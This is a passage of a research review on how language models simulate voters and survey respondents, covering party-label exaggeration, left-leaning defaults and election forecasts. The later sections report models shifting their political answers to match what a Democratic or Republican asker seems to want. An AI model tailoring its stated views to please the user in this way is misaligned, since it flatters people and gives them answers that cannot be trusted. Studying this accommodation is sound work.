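Kreutner and colleagues point out that the models predict the centre-left and liberal groups best and the groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst, in line with the models' known lean. But the personas barely beat a baseline that always answers yes for the Socialists, and scored slightly below it for Renew. The personas made the largest difference on the right, though scores there stayed low. A persona prompt can evidently move a model far from its default, but not all the way to how a far-right member votes.

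Most of that change came from the party label. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompts giving only the member's name scored 0.681, those adding the national party scored 0.722, and those with the full description scored 0.728. Even so, the simulated members of a party were only slightly more uniform than the real ones, with a median variance of 0.11 against 0.13. The label's exaggeration may have been small because real members already vote with their party so often.

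Letting the model reason in open text before it chose an answer helped a little. With the attribute descriptions, the score rose from 0.772 to 0.793 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.773 to 0.789 for Qwen2.5 72B and from 0.687 to 0.728 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.688 to 0.670 for Qwen2.5 7B. The effect was not statistically significant for either Qwen model, and for the Llama models it depended on the type of description.

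Reasoning changed the smallest Qwen model's answers more than its score. When its personas came from Wikipedia summaries, the model voted "for" 95.1% of the time without reasoning and 83.7% with it, and the number of abstentions it predicted correctly rose from 19 to 199. Kreutner and colleagues recommend open-ended reasoning for these reasons. But reasoning doesn't always prevent one-sided votes, since Kang's agents also wrote out their reasons before voting.

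### Ideology or a habit of saying yes

Kreutner and colleagues also had the models vote without a persona. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each backed 43 of the 47 proposals, Llama 3.1 8B backed 46, and Qwen2.5 7B backed 39. Three of the models voted most like the Socialists and Renew, and the fourth voted most like the Greens. Kreutner and colleagues take this as further evidence of a progressive lean.

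A tendency to vote "for" could also explain the resemblance. A program that always votes "for" would agree with about 94% of the Socialists' votes and 93% of Renew's, so anything that nearly always does so will resemble a member of those two groups, whatever its reasons.

The selection of votes makes the two explanations harder to separate. Kreutner and colleagues kept only proposals that had their own press release and debate, which excluded the votes on migration and asylum because the parliament debated them as one package. A progressive voter and one who simply tends to approve proposals would probably have voted differently on these more often than on, say, ozone-depleting substances.

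The speeches could also have encouraged yes votes, because about 67% of them favoured the proposal. To check, Kreutner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite every speech to argue the opposite. Without a persona, that model's "for" votes then fell from 43 to 32 and those of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46 to 38, while neither Qwen model changed its votes. The speeches therefore explain some of the Llama models' support but none of the Qwen models' support. Llama 3.1 70B still backed 68% of the proposals after reading mostly hostile speeches, and the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to policy preferences or a habit of voting yes.

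When the experiment was repeated with personas, agents playing centrist and centre-left members mostly kept their votes, while those playing members of the far left and the right switched much more often. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models struggle to maintain views that differ from their defaults. Alternatively, the model's votes for these members may have been less certain to begin with, so that any new argument could change them.

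Language models seem unlikely to have a general habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions with two neutral options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no format made all five choose the negative option more often, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five preferred "no" even when "no" meant agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. This evidence is indirect because all the texts were legal ones, such as contract clauses, and judging whether a clause is valid isn't much like supporting a law.

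Larger sets of votes suggest that ideology, and not only a habit of agreeing, shapes how models vote. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had mostly small, older models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the persuasive preambles and kept only the action that each motion demanded. The models generally landed in the centre or centre-left. A habit of voting yes could explain some of this if left-wing parties support more motions. But the models also showed entity bias, a change in the answer caused by a party's name rather than the content, against right-conservative parties in all three countries. Indiscriminate agreement wouldn't explain a bias against those parties in particular. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a similar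 pattern in 66 models that answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that compares Swiss voters with politicians. All of them clustered left of the parliament's centre, nearest two centrist parties.

The lean is therefore real, but the 43 votes out of 47 are weak evidence for it. Most of the proposals sounded beneficial, like those against forced labour and violence against women, and models may approve of whatever sounds beneficial. Having the same model also vote on repealing each law would be a better test. A model that tends to vote yes would support both the law and its repeal, while a progressive one would support only one of them.

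### Debates with a neutral participant

Agents in these elections and parliaments vote alone, but in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent argued about abortion, gun control, illegal immigration and a polluting factory. The shortest description of the neutral agent was "You are Sam, an American." The researchers ran each debate ten times, with opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly every statement agreed with a fixed claim, for example that the US should adopt strict gun laws.

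The neutral agents generally ended up closer to the Democrats, and the Republicans tended to drift toward them. Results varied by topic in the baseline debates, which used Llama 3.2. The neutral agent stayed in the middle on abortion, the Republican grew more opposed to gun control as the debate went on, and all three agents opposed building the factory.

Sam's prompt is almost a default prompt with a name, so default filling would produce Sam's position near the Democrats. It is harder to say whether that position is an error, because Bandaru and colleagues don't compare the agents with real Americans, and people without a party can side with the Democrats on a particular question. The longer descriptions also gave the neutral agent a life story and a list of trusted news sources, including NPR and the *Financial Times*, and these details could themselves suggest political views.

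Bandaru and colleagues found that like-minded agents did not grow more extreme when they debated in pairs. When both were Republicans, one agent often dropped its role and argued the other side. An earlier debate study by Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that like-minded agents did not grow more extreme. But when Bandaru and colleagues added a neutral agent to the pair, attitudes became more extreme in three of the eight combinations of party and topic: two Republicans on immigration, and two Democrats on guns and on abortion.

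Bandaru and colleagues call these cases echo chambers, in which people who agree make one another's views more extreme. A simpler explanation is possible, because they told the partisan agents to influence the neutral one. Adding a neutral agent therefore gave the partisans someone to persuade and a reason to argue more strongly. Running the same debates without that instruction would show whether agreement alone has any effect.

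### A simulation that picked the right winner

By contrast, *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported success in simulating the 2024 presidential election in seven swing states, with 1,000 agents in each. Each agent's description included state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion, but not party or ideology. The prompt summarised the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, and the agent gave a probability for Donald Trump, for Kamala Harris, and for voting for someone else or not at all. Averaging these probabilities gave Trump every state except Nevada, which the simulation missed by 0.17 points. In the actual election, he won all seven.

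Zhou and colleagues used the April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max for this result and also published figures for other models. The table shows how many states each model called correctly and Trump's simulated lead in Pennsylvania, which he actually won by less than two points.

| Model | States called correctly | Trump's lead in Pennsylvania (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 6 of 7 | 4 |
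| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 2 of 7 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 of 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 of 7 | 25 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 of 7 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 7 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 7 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 7 | 56 |

The models that called all seven states correctly were far off on the margin. Because Trump won all seven, any model with a large enough tilt toward him would get every state right, so seven correct calls are little more evidence of accuracy than one. Zhou and colleagues write that all the models they tested predicted a Republican win in Pennsylvania, but their figures show Harris ahead there in the September version of Qwen-Max. They describe their choice of the April version as "fortuitous".

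Most of these models favoured the Republican, the opposite of what we would expect from a progressive default. The briefing on the candidates probably explains this. In Georgia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Harris 6 points ahead with no briefing and 2 points ahead with one that Zhou and colleagues call neutral. In the runs used for the table, which also included a supposedly neutral briefing, it put Trump 22 points ahead.

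The briefing in the published main prompt lists positions along with the voters each might attract, and describes Trump as "particularly appealing" to people worried about illegal immigration. When Zhou and colleagues tried eight versions of the briefing in Pennsylvania, support for Harris ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. Several versions drop whole sentences, although the researchers call the differences minor rephrasing. The highest figure came from a version without the remarks on voter appeal. The simulation's result therefore depends partly on the researchers' account of the electorate.

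Individual agents' answers were no steadier. One agent, a Protestant woman over 75, gave Trump 0.3 and Harris 0.5 when the answer form listed Trump first, but Harris 0.3 and Trump 0.5 when it listed Harris first. The model had written the same numbers in the same order both times, regardless of the names.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this instability and present FlockVote as both a forecast and a laboratory for studying such flaws. They also say that matching the state results validates their "virtual society", but this doesn't follow, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the total.

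Yu and colleagues' best method came within about 5 points of the real 2020 state results, with almost no overall bias toward either party. But it gave Trump a lead of 47.6 points among men, when his real lead among them was 2 points.

The same simulations produced vote totals that looked good, but they overstated the effect of ideology on individual votes, a case of label exaggeration. Yu and colleagues estimated that each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of voting Republican by about 4.6 among real survey respondents (e^1.53, where 1.53 is the estimated coefficient) and by about 141 among GPT-4o's voters in 2024 (e^4.95). With three other models, ideology predicted the vote so perfectly that the calculation failed.

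### Elections the model has already read about

A simulation of a past election has a further weakness, because the model may have learned the result in training. Zhou and colleagues chose the 2024 election because their main model predates it. The result therefore could not have influenced that model, but it could have influenced the researchers' choices, since they published a year later and report no forecast registered before election night. Someone who knows the result and can choose among nine models and eight briefings can probably find a combination that matches it.

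Having an election's result in its training data doesn't guarantee that a model will simulate the election well. Li's simulated electorates also drifted left in 2016 and 2020, and in Kang's bare-prompt runs, the candidate who lost South Korea's 2022 election won with both models.

Election results in the training data may still bias simulated votes. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the demographics of real survey respondents, it produced a Republican share of 63% for 2016 (the respondents' real figure was 47.7%) and 30% for 2020 (against 41.2%). Adding information about the campaign increased both errors, moving the shares to 66% and 10%. In both elections, the model overestimated the winner's share. A leftward lean alone would not have favoured Trump in 2016. In the 2024 election, which came after the model's training data, the demographic prompt produced a 21-point error toward Harris,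 who lost. This pattern fits a model that leans left when the result is not in its training data and toward the winner when it is, although two elections from the training period are too few to establish that.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasting questions about events after a model's training with questions whose answers it could have seen but was told to ignore. When the answers could have been in their training data, the models produced plausible reasoning that led to the remembered answer. The study suggests that knowledge of elections is especially hard to suppress because so much text covers them. *ExAnte* (2025) similarly found that models given a cutoff date leaked more information from after that date about the events they remembered best.

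Hiding the names is another option. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) replaced people, places and dates in factual claims with placeholders, and a recent model became much worse at telling true claims from false ones. Masking also removes useful information, so to separate that effect from lost recall, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the events. From this comparison, they attributed most of the recent model's drop to lost recall. An election simulation could copy this design, but it would lose more useful information, because a ballot without party names gives the agent little to base its vote on.

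Comparing a model's predictions with individual votes is safer than comparing them with vote totals. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which predicts how respondents to a German survey voted in 2017, warns that its models have probably seen the national result and could use it without considering the person described. But the remembered result shows only how common each vote was, not which respondents cast it.

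## Simulated survey respondents compared with real people

Survey answers can reveal errors that can't be seen in an election total, because they show which opinions the same person holds. Suppose 100 people are asked whether they want banks regulated and whether they want more care for veterans, and each question gets 50 yeses. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 50 people will give the same answer to both questions. If everyone who wants banks regulated also wants more care for veterans, all 100 will. A simulation could therefore match every total and still contain no one with mixed opinions, even though these are the voters campaigns most want to find.

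### Predicting one person's answers

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested how well models predict individual people's answers, using a telephone survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three open models each respondent's background and answers to 28 questions, along with figures on how the whole population had answered. The models then predicted that respondent's answers to 14 other questions.

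The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 52.1% of the answers exactly right. Always choosing the most common answer would have got 46.6% right, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, got 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. Using information about each person therefore improved the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, less than half the random forest's gain of 11.7 points. Ku and colleagues emphasise that the model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on the survey, though most of that accuracy could be achieved by always choosing the most common answer.

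The models did best on questions closely tied to party. On average they got 67% right on which party would best improve welfare and 63% on how well the government had handled COVID-19, but only 47% on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country. They got 23% right on independence from China or unification with it, while the random forest got 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on this subject.

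The random forest also tended to do better on the party questions, so the pattern partly reflects how Taiwanese voters think. A model that relies on party will often be right where opinion follows party, but elsewhere it will make people look more consistent than they are.

### Measuring label exaggeration

Bang and colleagues measured this error in three US surveys. In the first, 622 users of MTurk, an online platform for paid tasks, answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people's answers to 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, abortion and trust in institutions. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

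The personas included age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. One was a white, college-educated man in his thirties, a strong Democrat and a liberal. Bang and colleagues then used four statistics to compare the agents' answers with those of the real people they represented.

One statistic is the average correlation between answers on different issues, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. A correlation of 0 means that one answer tells you nothing about the other, and 1 or −1 means that it tells you everything. In the example of the banks and the veterans, where half the people say yes to each question, the correlation is

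r = (m − 50) / 50,

where m is the number of people who answer both questions the same way. If 55 people do, r is 0.10. The agents' correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as high as real people's. Here, that would mean an r of 0.16 to 0.46, with 58 to 73 people giving matching answers instead of 55.

The other three statistics concern party. The invented example below shows four Democrats and four Republicans answering one question on a seven-point scale.

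| | Democrats' answers | Republicans' answers | Gap between party averages | Standard deviation within each party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Agents | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 67% |

The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from their own party's average. The last column gives the share of the total variance that party explains, which depends on both the gap between the parties and the spread within them. Among the real people, each party's average is half a point from the overall average of 4, which contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to a total variance of 2.5, so party explains 10%. Among the agents, each party's average is a full point away and the total variance is only 1.5, so party explains 1 / 1.5, or 67%. Doubling the gap and halving the spread makes party's share almost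 seven times as large. Comparing only the overall averages would miss this error, because they are 4 in both rows.

The actual results are similar in size. Each figure in the next table is the agents' value divided by the real respondents' value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Survey | Correlation across issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
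|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MTurk | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | MTurk | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | MTurk | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

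Chance can't explain differences this large. When Bang and colleagues compared two groups of real people in the same way, every ratio fell between 0.98 and 1.20. The models exaggerate in different ways. Qwen's simulated partisans disagree among themselves almost as much as real ones, and it mainly errs by putting the parties too far apart. Gemma and GPT-6.1-Sol also make the members of each party too similar.

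### Whether better models would help

GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model and the only frontier model in the comparison, was the most extreme on every measure. This suggests that label exaggeration may not disappear as models improve, but the evidence comes from one survey, and the models were tested differently. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 14 questions in a single call, whereas the open models answered each question separately and could not adjust one answer to fit another. This difference may explain some of GPT-6.1-Sol's extra coherence. Asking it the questions one at a time would show how much.

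Results from the two open models suggest another reason for doubt. Bang and colleagues also measured consistency, or how closely a persona's answers match when the model answers the same question twice. On the MTurk questions, Qwen's consistency was 0.62 times that of real people who answered again ten days later, and Gemma's was 1.09 times. In the same runs, correlations across issues were 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Bang and colleagues had first adjusted the totals for each question in these runs to match the human totals.

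Random variation weakens correlations, roughly in proportion to the loss of consistency. Dividing by consistency therefore gives a rough estimate of how closely the underlying opinions go together:

- Qwen: 1.54 / 0.62 ≈ 2.5
- Gemma: 2.43 / 1.09 ≈ 2.2

By this estimate, Qwen's personas are at least as stereotyped as Gemma's, but their erratic answers make the stereotyping harder to see. A better model that played each persona more consistently would remove the noise but not the stereotyping. One frontier model can't establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that the next one will solve the problem.

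### Why the label takes over

Bang and colleagues explain the pattern with political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 account of public opinion. Converse argued that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. People who follow politics closely tend to hold all of their side's positions, while most others form opinions issue by issue. A Republican who wants lower taxes may also want more spending on veterans, and may never have thought of the two as related.

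When a prompt includes a party label such as "strong Republican", the person's age, education and other details hardly affect the model's answers to political questions. The simulated public therefore consists almost entirely of committed partisans, who in Converse's account are a minority of the real public. To correct this, Bang and colleagues propose giving each agent lasting disagreements with its own party.

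The training text may be one reason, because people who write about politics and mention their party are probably more engaged than the average voter. A model trained on their writing would learn a tighter link between party labels and opinions than exists in the population. Bang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) suggests that converting a survey into a prompt adds to the problem. A survey asks everyone for a position on every question, including people who rarely think about the subject. A persona then presents each answer as a fact about the person, with no indication of how much it matters to them. The agent therefore reads about its party before every answer, even if the person it represents thinks about that party only when a pollster calls.

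Michailidis and colleagues built personas from the answers of real people in the 2020 American National Election Studies and had GPT-4o-mini rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between an agent's ratings of its own party and the other party was about 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Every Democratic and Republican agent also called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. The survey had no matching questions, so it is unclear how far these answers depart from real opinion, although unanimity among real people is implausible.

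The wording of the personas may account for part of the 15 points. The prompt described respondents as hating any group they had rated 10 or below and loving any group they had rated 90 or above. A model told that a respondent "hates" the other party could reasonably rate it 0, even if the respondent had rated it 10.

Simulated people are also too coherent in non-political surveys, so party labels can't be the whole explanation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. A simulated employee's answers typically varied by 0.79 points around their own average, compared with 1.19 for a real employee. A simple program could distinguish the simulated questionnaires from the real ones almost perfectly.

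Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored how well each simulation reproduced the overall structure of the human answers. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical method that copied the correlations in other employees' answers, without using a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. Models generally seem to make simulated people's answers coherent, and in politics they make those answers fit the party label.

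### Missing results for independents and moderates

Bang and colleagues report no separate results for independents or moderates. Their party gap compares Democrats with Republicans, and their other figures average over groups. The results are therefore good evidence of label exaggeration but provide almost no evidence about default filling.

When people in the MTurk survey answered the same questions ten days apart, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans. Only 253 people in the tested half answered twice, so the difference between these groups may be due to chance, but there is no sign that independents answered at random. An agent that plays an independent by giving erratic answers therefore also misrepresents them, even if its answers average out to the right total.

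*Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), an early test, found that simulated answers closely matched those of the American National Election Studies as a whole but were least accurate for independents. Answers for Democrats and Republicans were also inaccurate, because the agents playing party supporters made choices that were too extreme.

A language model seems to predict moderates' answers better when asked about moderates as a group than when told to answer as one. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and five levels of ideology. They either asked the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, or told it to answer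 as one member of the group and repeated this 20 times.

When asked for percentages, the model estimated moderates' average answer more accurately than any other ideological group's. Its error was larger by about 5% of the answer scale for conservatives and 6.5% for the very conservative, but by only about 1% for the two liberal groups. Moderates' average answer tends to lie between the two sides, so a guess near the middle would rarely be far off, even without specific information about moderates. The training data for GPT-4o-mini may also have included summaries of the survey.

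Role-play gave a worse estimate of the average answer than asking for percentages did in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. In many of them, the model gave the same answer all 20 times, while real groups were far more divided. Gong and colleagues don't break these errors down by ideology, so the test can't show whether the errors were largest for moderates. It does show that a model can describe a group's disagreements reasonably well but fail to reproduce them when it plays the members one at a time. Jang and colleagues found the same problem when they told GPT-4o which percentages to produce. For a researcher who needs only the overall opinion of moderates, asking for percentages is more accurate and much cheaper.

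### Personas without a party

Leaving the party label out of a persona prevents it from having too much influence. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested personas without one in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They took American respondents from the World Values Survey, an international academic survey, and described each by gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two models answered 31 questions in each person's role, and then again with no persona. This produced more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs for comparing simulated and real answers.

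The personas made almost no overall difference:

| Model | Exact matches without a persona | Exact matches with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. There was also no clear gain on a second measure, which gave partial credit for near misses.

Personas changed accuracy only slightly overall, but more within some groups. With Llama, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and from 32.9% to 36.2% for the least educated, but fell from 38.4% to 37.5% for the most educated. The worst result was a fall from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas can move errors from one group to another without changing the total.

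The evidence of harm to particular groups is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The largest changes tended to be in small groups (one, farm owners, had only four people). The two models give about 90 comparisons of exact accuracy by group, and only the drop for people who had never worked reaches the usual 5% significance level. We would expect chance alone to produce a few such results. The finding that the personas didn't help is firmer, although both models are small and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

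The missing political information probably explains why. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave agents eight attributes, including party and ideology, and found that most of the effect on the answers came from those two. Without them, little in the prompt moves the model away from its default answers. Leaving out political labels therefore keeps the model from exaggerating their effect, but it also makes the model rely more on its defaults.

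### Averages that conceal strong views

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model can look moderate on average because its strong views on different subjects cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. An agent with the right average may therefore still not answer like a moderate.

To compare this inconsistency with that of real voters, Aldahoul and colleagues scored every conservative answer +1 and every liberal answer −1, then calculated the variance of the 46 answers from each model and each respondent in the Cooperative Election Study. The median voter had a variance of 0.79. The models were about as consistent as strong partisans, with an average variance of 0.60 compared with 0.61.

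This measure can't show whether strong views are cancelling out. Because every answer is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, and the variance depends only on the average answer a:

variance = 1 − a².

A person who gives 23 conservative and 23 liberal answers has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, whether they feel strongly about all 46 questions or hardly care about any of them, because the survey accepts only support or opposition. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to about 33 or 34 of the 46 answers on the same side, and the models' 0.60 to about 37 or 38.

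The scores for separate issues are better evidence, but they give the argument only limited support. Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of all the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Views can cancel out only if there are enough on both sides, and nearly all the extreme positions here were liberal.

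When the models voted as members of Congress, they sided with each party on a similar number of bills. But as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, it is often hard to tell from a bill's description which party would support it. Some of the balance may therefore come from guessing.

The clearest case of liberal and conservative answers cancelling out comes from ordinary conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three other models classify 883 sets of answers. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast took sides much more often than the original ChatGPT, with 20% of its answers liberal and 13% conservative, compared with 13% and 6.5% for ChatGPT. Yet Grok looked almost as balanced when measured by the difference between liberal and conservative answers, which was 7 points to the left for Grok and 6 for ChatGPT. The exact percentages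 are uncertain because the three classifying models often labeled the same answers differently.

None of these models was given a moderate persona. To test whether a moderate persona masks strong views, researchers would need to assign one to the models, ask how strongly they support each policy, and compare the answers with those of real moderates.

Errors can also cancel out across questions. Chapala and colleagues measured how much more models favoured socially approved answers, such as support for racial diversity, than real Americans did. On a scale where 0 means no difference from people, Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest average bias of three models, at 0.117. But it favoured the approved answer too much on some questions and too little on others, such as gay marriage. Ignoring the direction of each error raised the average to 0.178.

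## Experiments that change one line of the prompt

Comparing agents with real people shows how far a simulated electorate is off, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Kang's bare and rewritten prompts, for example, differ in the voter's orientation, the party cues and the account of what moderates are like, so any of these could explain the fall from 82% to 59%. An experiment can isolate a cause by keeping the model, the question and the answer options the same and changing a single line. For n questions, the effect of that line is

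effect = (1/n) Σ [answer to question i with the line − answer to question i without it].

If a question always draws a left-leaning answer, it does so both with and without the line, so its slant cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes from the line and random variation, and repeating the calls shows how large the random variation is. The method can't show why the line matters, because one sentence may affect a language model in several ways.

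### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

Törnberg and Schimmel used this design to test whether language models' left lean depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and all six leaned left under a default prompt. They then repeated the Political Compass Test, the Pew Political Typology and the 500 survey items that divide Democrats and Republicans most, sometimes with an opening line about the asker. The two phases produced 30,990 responses in total.

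The table shows the main results. The middle column gives the range across the six models on the 500 survey items. The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive items, in which the models also had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Line before the question | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted |
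|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative line put all six models on the Republican side of the midpoint. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models, moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from left to right of centre. GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. Random variation can't explain shifts of this size, because most answers stayed the same when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the calls.

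Three other opening lines introduced the asker as a researcher. The line naming a university that audits AI changed the share by no more than 5 points in any model. The line naming the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, moved the answers to the right, though less than the openly Republican line did. The line naming the progressive Center for American Progress had little effect.

### Is the effect really eight times as strong on one side?

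Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative line moved the answers 8.0 times as far as the progressive line. They measure this movement with the Wasserstein distance. For a model that gives one answer, that distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale between that answer and each of a group's answers, rescaled to a maximum of 1. The conservative line brought the models 0.081 closer to Republicans, while the progressive line brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats. The imbalance appeared in all six models.

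The exact ratio means little because 0.010 is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive line left the distance to Democrats unchanged to three decimal places, so there is no meaningful ratio to calculate.

The measure can also miss movement to the left. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing. Among Democrats, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% choose options 1 to 4, and among Republicans, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% do.

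| Model's answer | Average steps from Democrats | Average steps from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Option 2 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Option 3 | 1.35 | 0.80 |

A model that answers 2 by default and 3 for a conservative gets 0.40 steps closer to Republicans. If it answers 1 for a progressive, it moves just as far along the scale, but the measure would show it no closer to Democrats, because many of them are to the right of option 1.

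Something similar probably happened in the experiment. The progressive line raised the share of items on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats by 10 to 17 points, but it didn't make the answers much more like those of Democrats. The imbalance remains when measured by these shares, but it is smaller. If we take the middle of each range in the first table, the progressive line multiplied the odds of an answer being closer to Democrats by about 3, and the conservative line divided them by about 7.

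Other studies don't find a consistent imbalance. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated users revealed their views over several turns before asking, for instance, whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Its answers therefore moved 1.6 points to the left and 2.0 to the right.

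The other systems mostly refused to take a side on abortion, though not always equally across users. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. When Grok 4.3 took a position, its answers averaged 0.07 with strongly conservative users and 4.05 with strongly liberal ones, so even the answers to strong liberals were slightly restrictive on average. Timoneda also scored the replies that the systems gave while users were still revealing their views. In those replies, most systems accommodated liberals more readily than conservatives.

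The wording of a question can produce the opposite imbalance. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on questions that used terms and assumptions typical of one political side. Broadly liberal wording moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline on a five-point scale, while wording from the other side moved them 0.23 points. Models can therefore move in either direction, by an amount that depends on the model, the topic and the type of cue.

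### Why the answers move

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute their results to accommodation. They argue that a model under the default prompt already responds as if the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so describing the asker as progressive changes little, while describing the asker as conservative reverses the expectation. Their main evidence is the 75% in the first table. Only 11% of replies under the default prompt named the Republican answer as the one the asker wanted.

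Each reply also contained the model's own answer, which weakens that evidence, because a model might attribute to the asker whatever it was about to answer itself. In a separate test, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the likely asker, and 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. The models rated this person's politics at 3.9 on average, where 1 is very liberal, 4 is the midpoint and 7 is very conservative. It is hard to see why someone so close to the middle would want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

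A better test is to replace the presumed researcher with someone else. If the default lean came mostly from tailoring answers to a left-leaning academic, it should shrink when an ordinary person asks. Törnberg and Schimmel ran this test on the 30 most divisive items, where the models' average distance from Democrats was 0.255 under the default prompt.

| Asker | Change in distance from Democrats |
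|---|---|
| "I'm an ordinary American answering a survey" | +0.035 |
| A retiree filling in a survey that came by mail | +0.032 |
| A student doing homework for a civics class | −0.008 |
| A progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| A conservative Republican | +0.469 |

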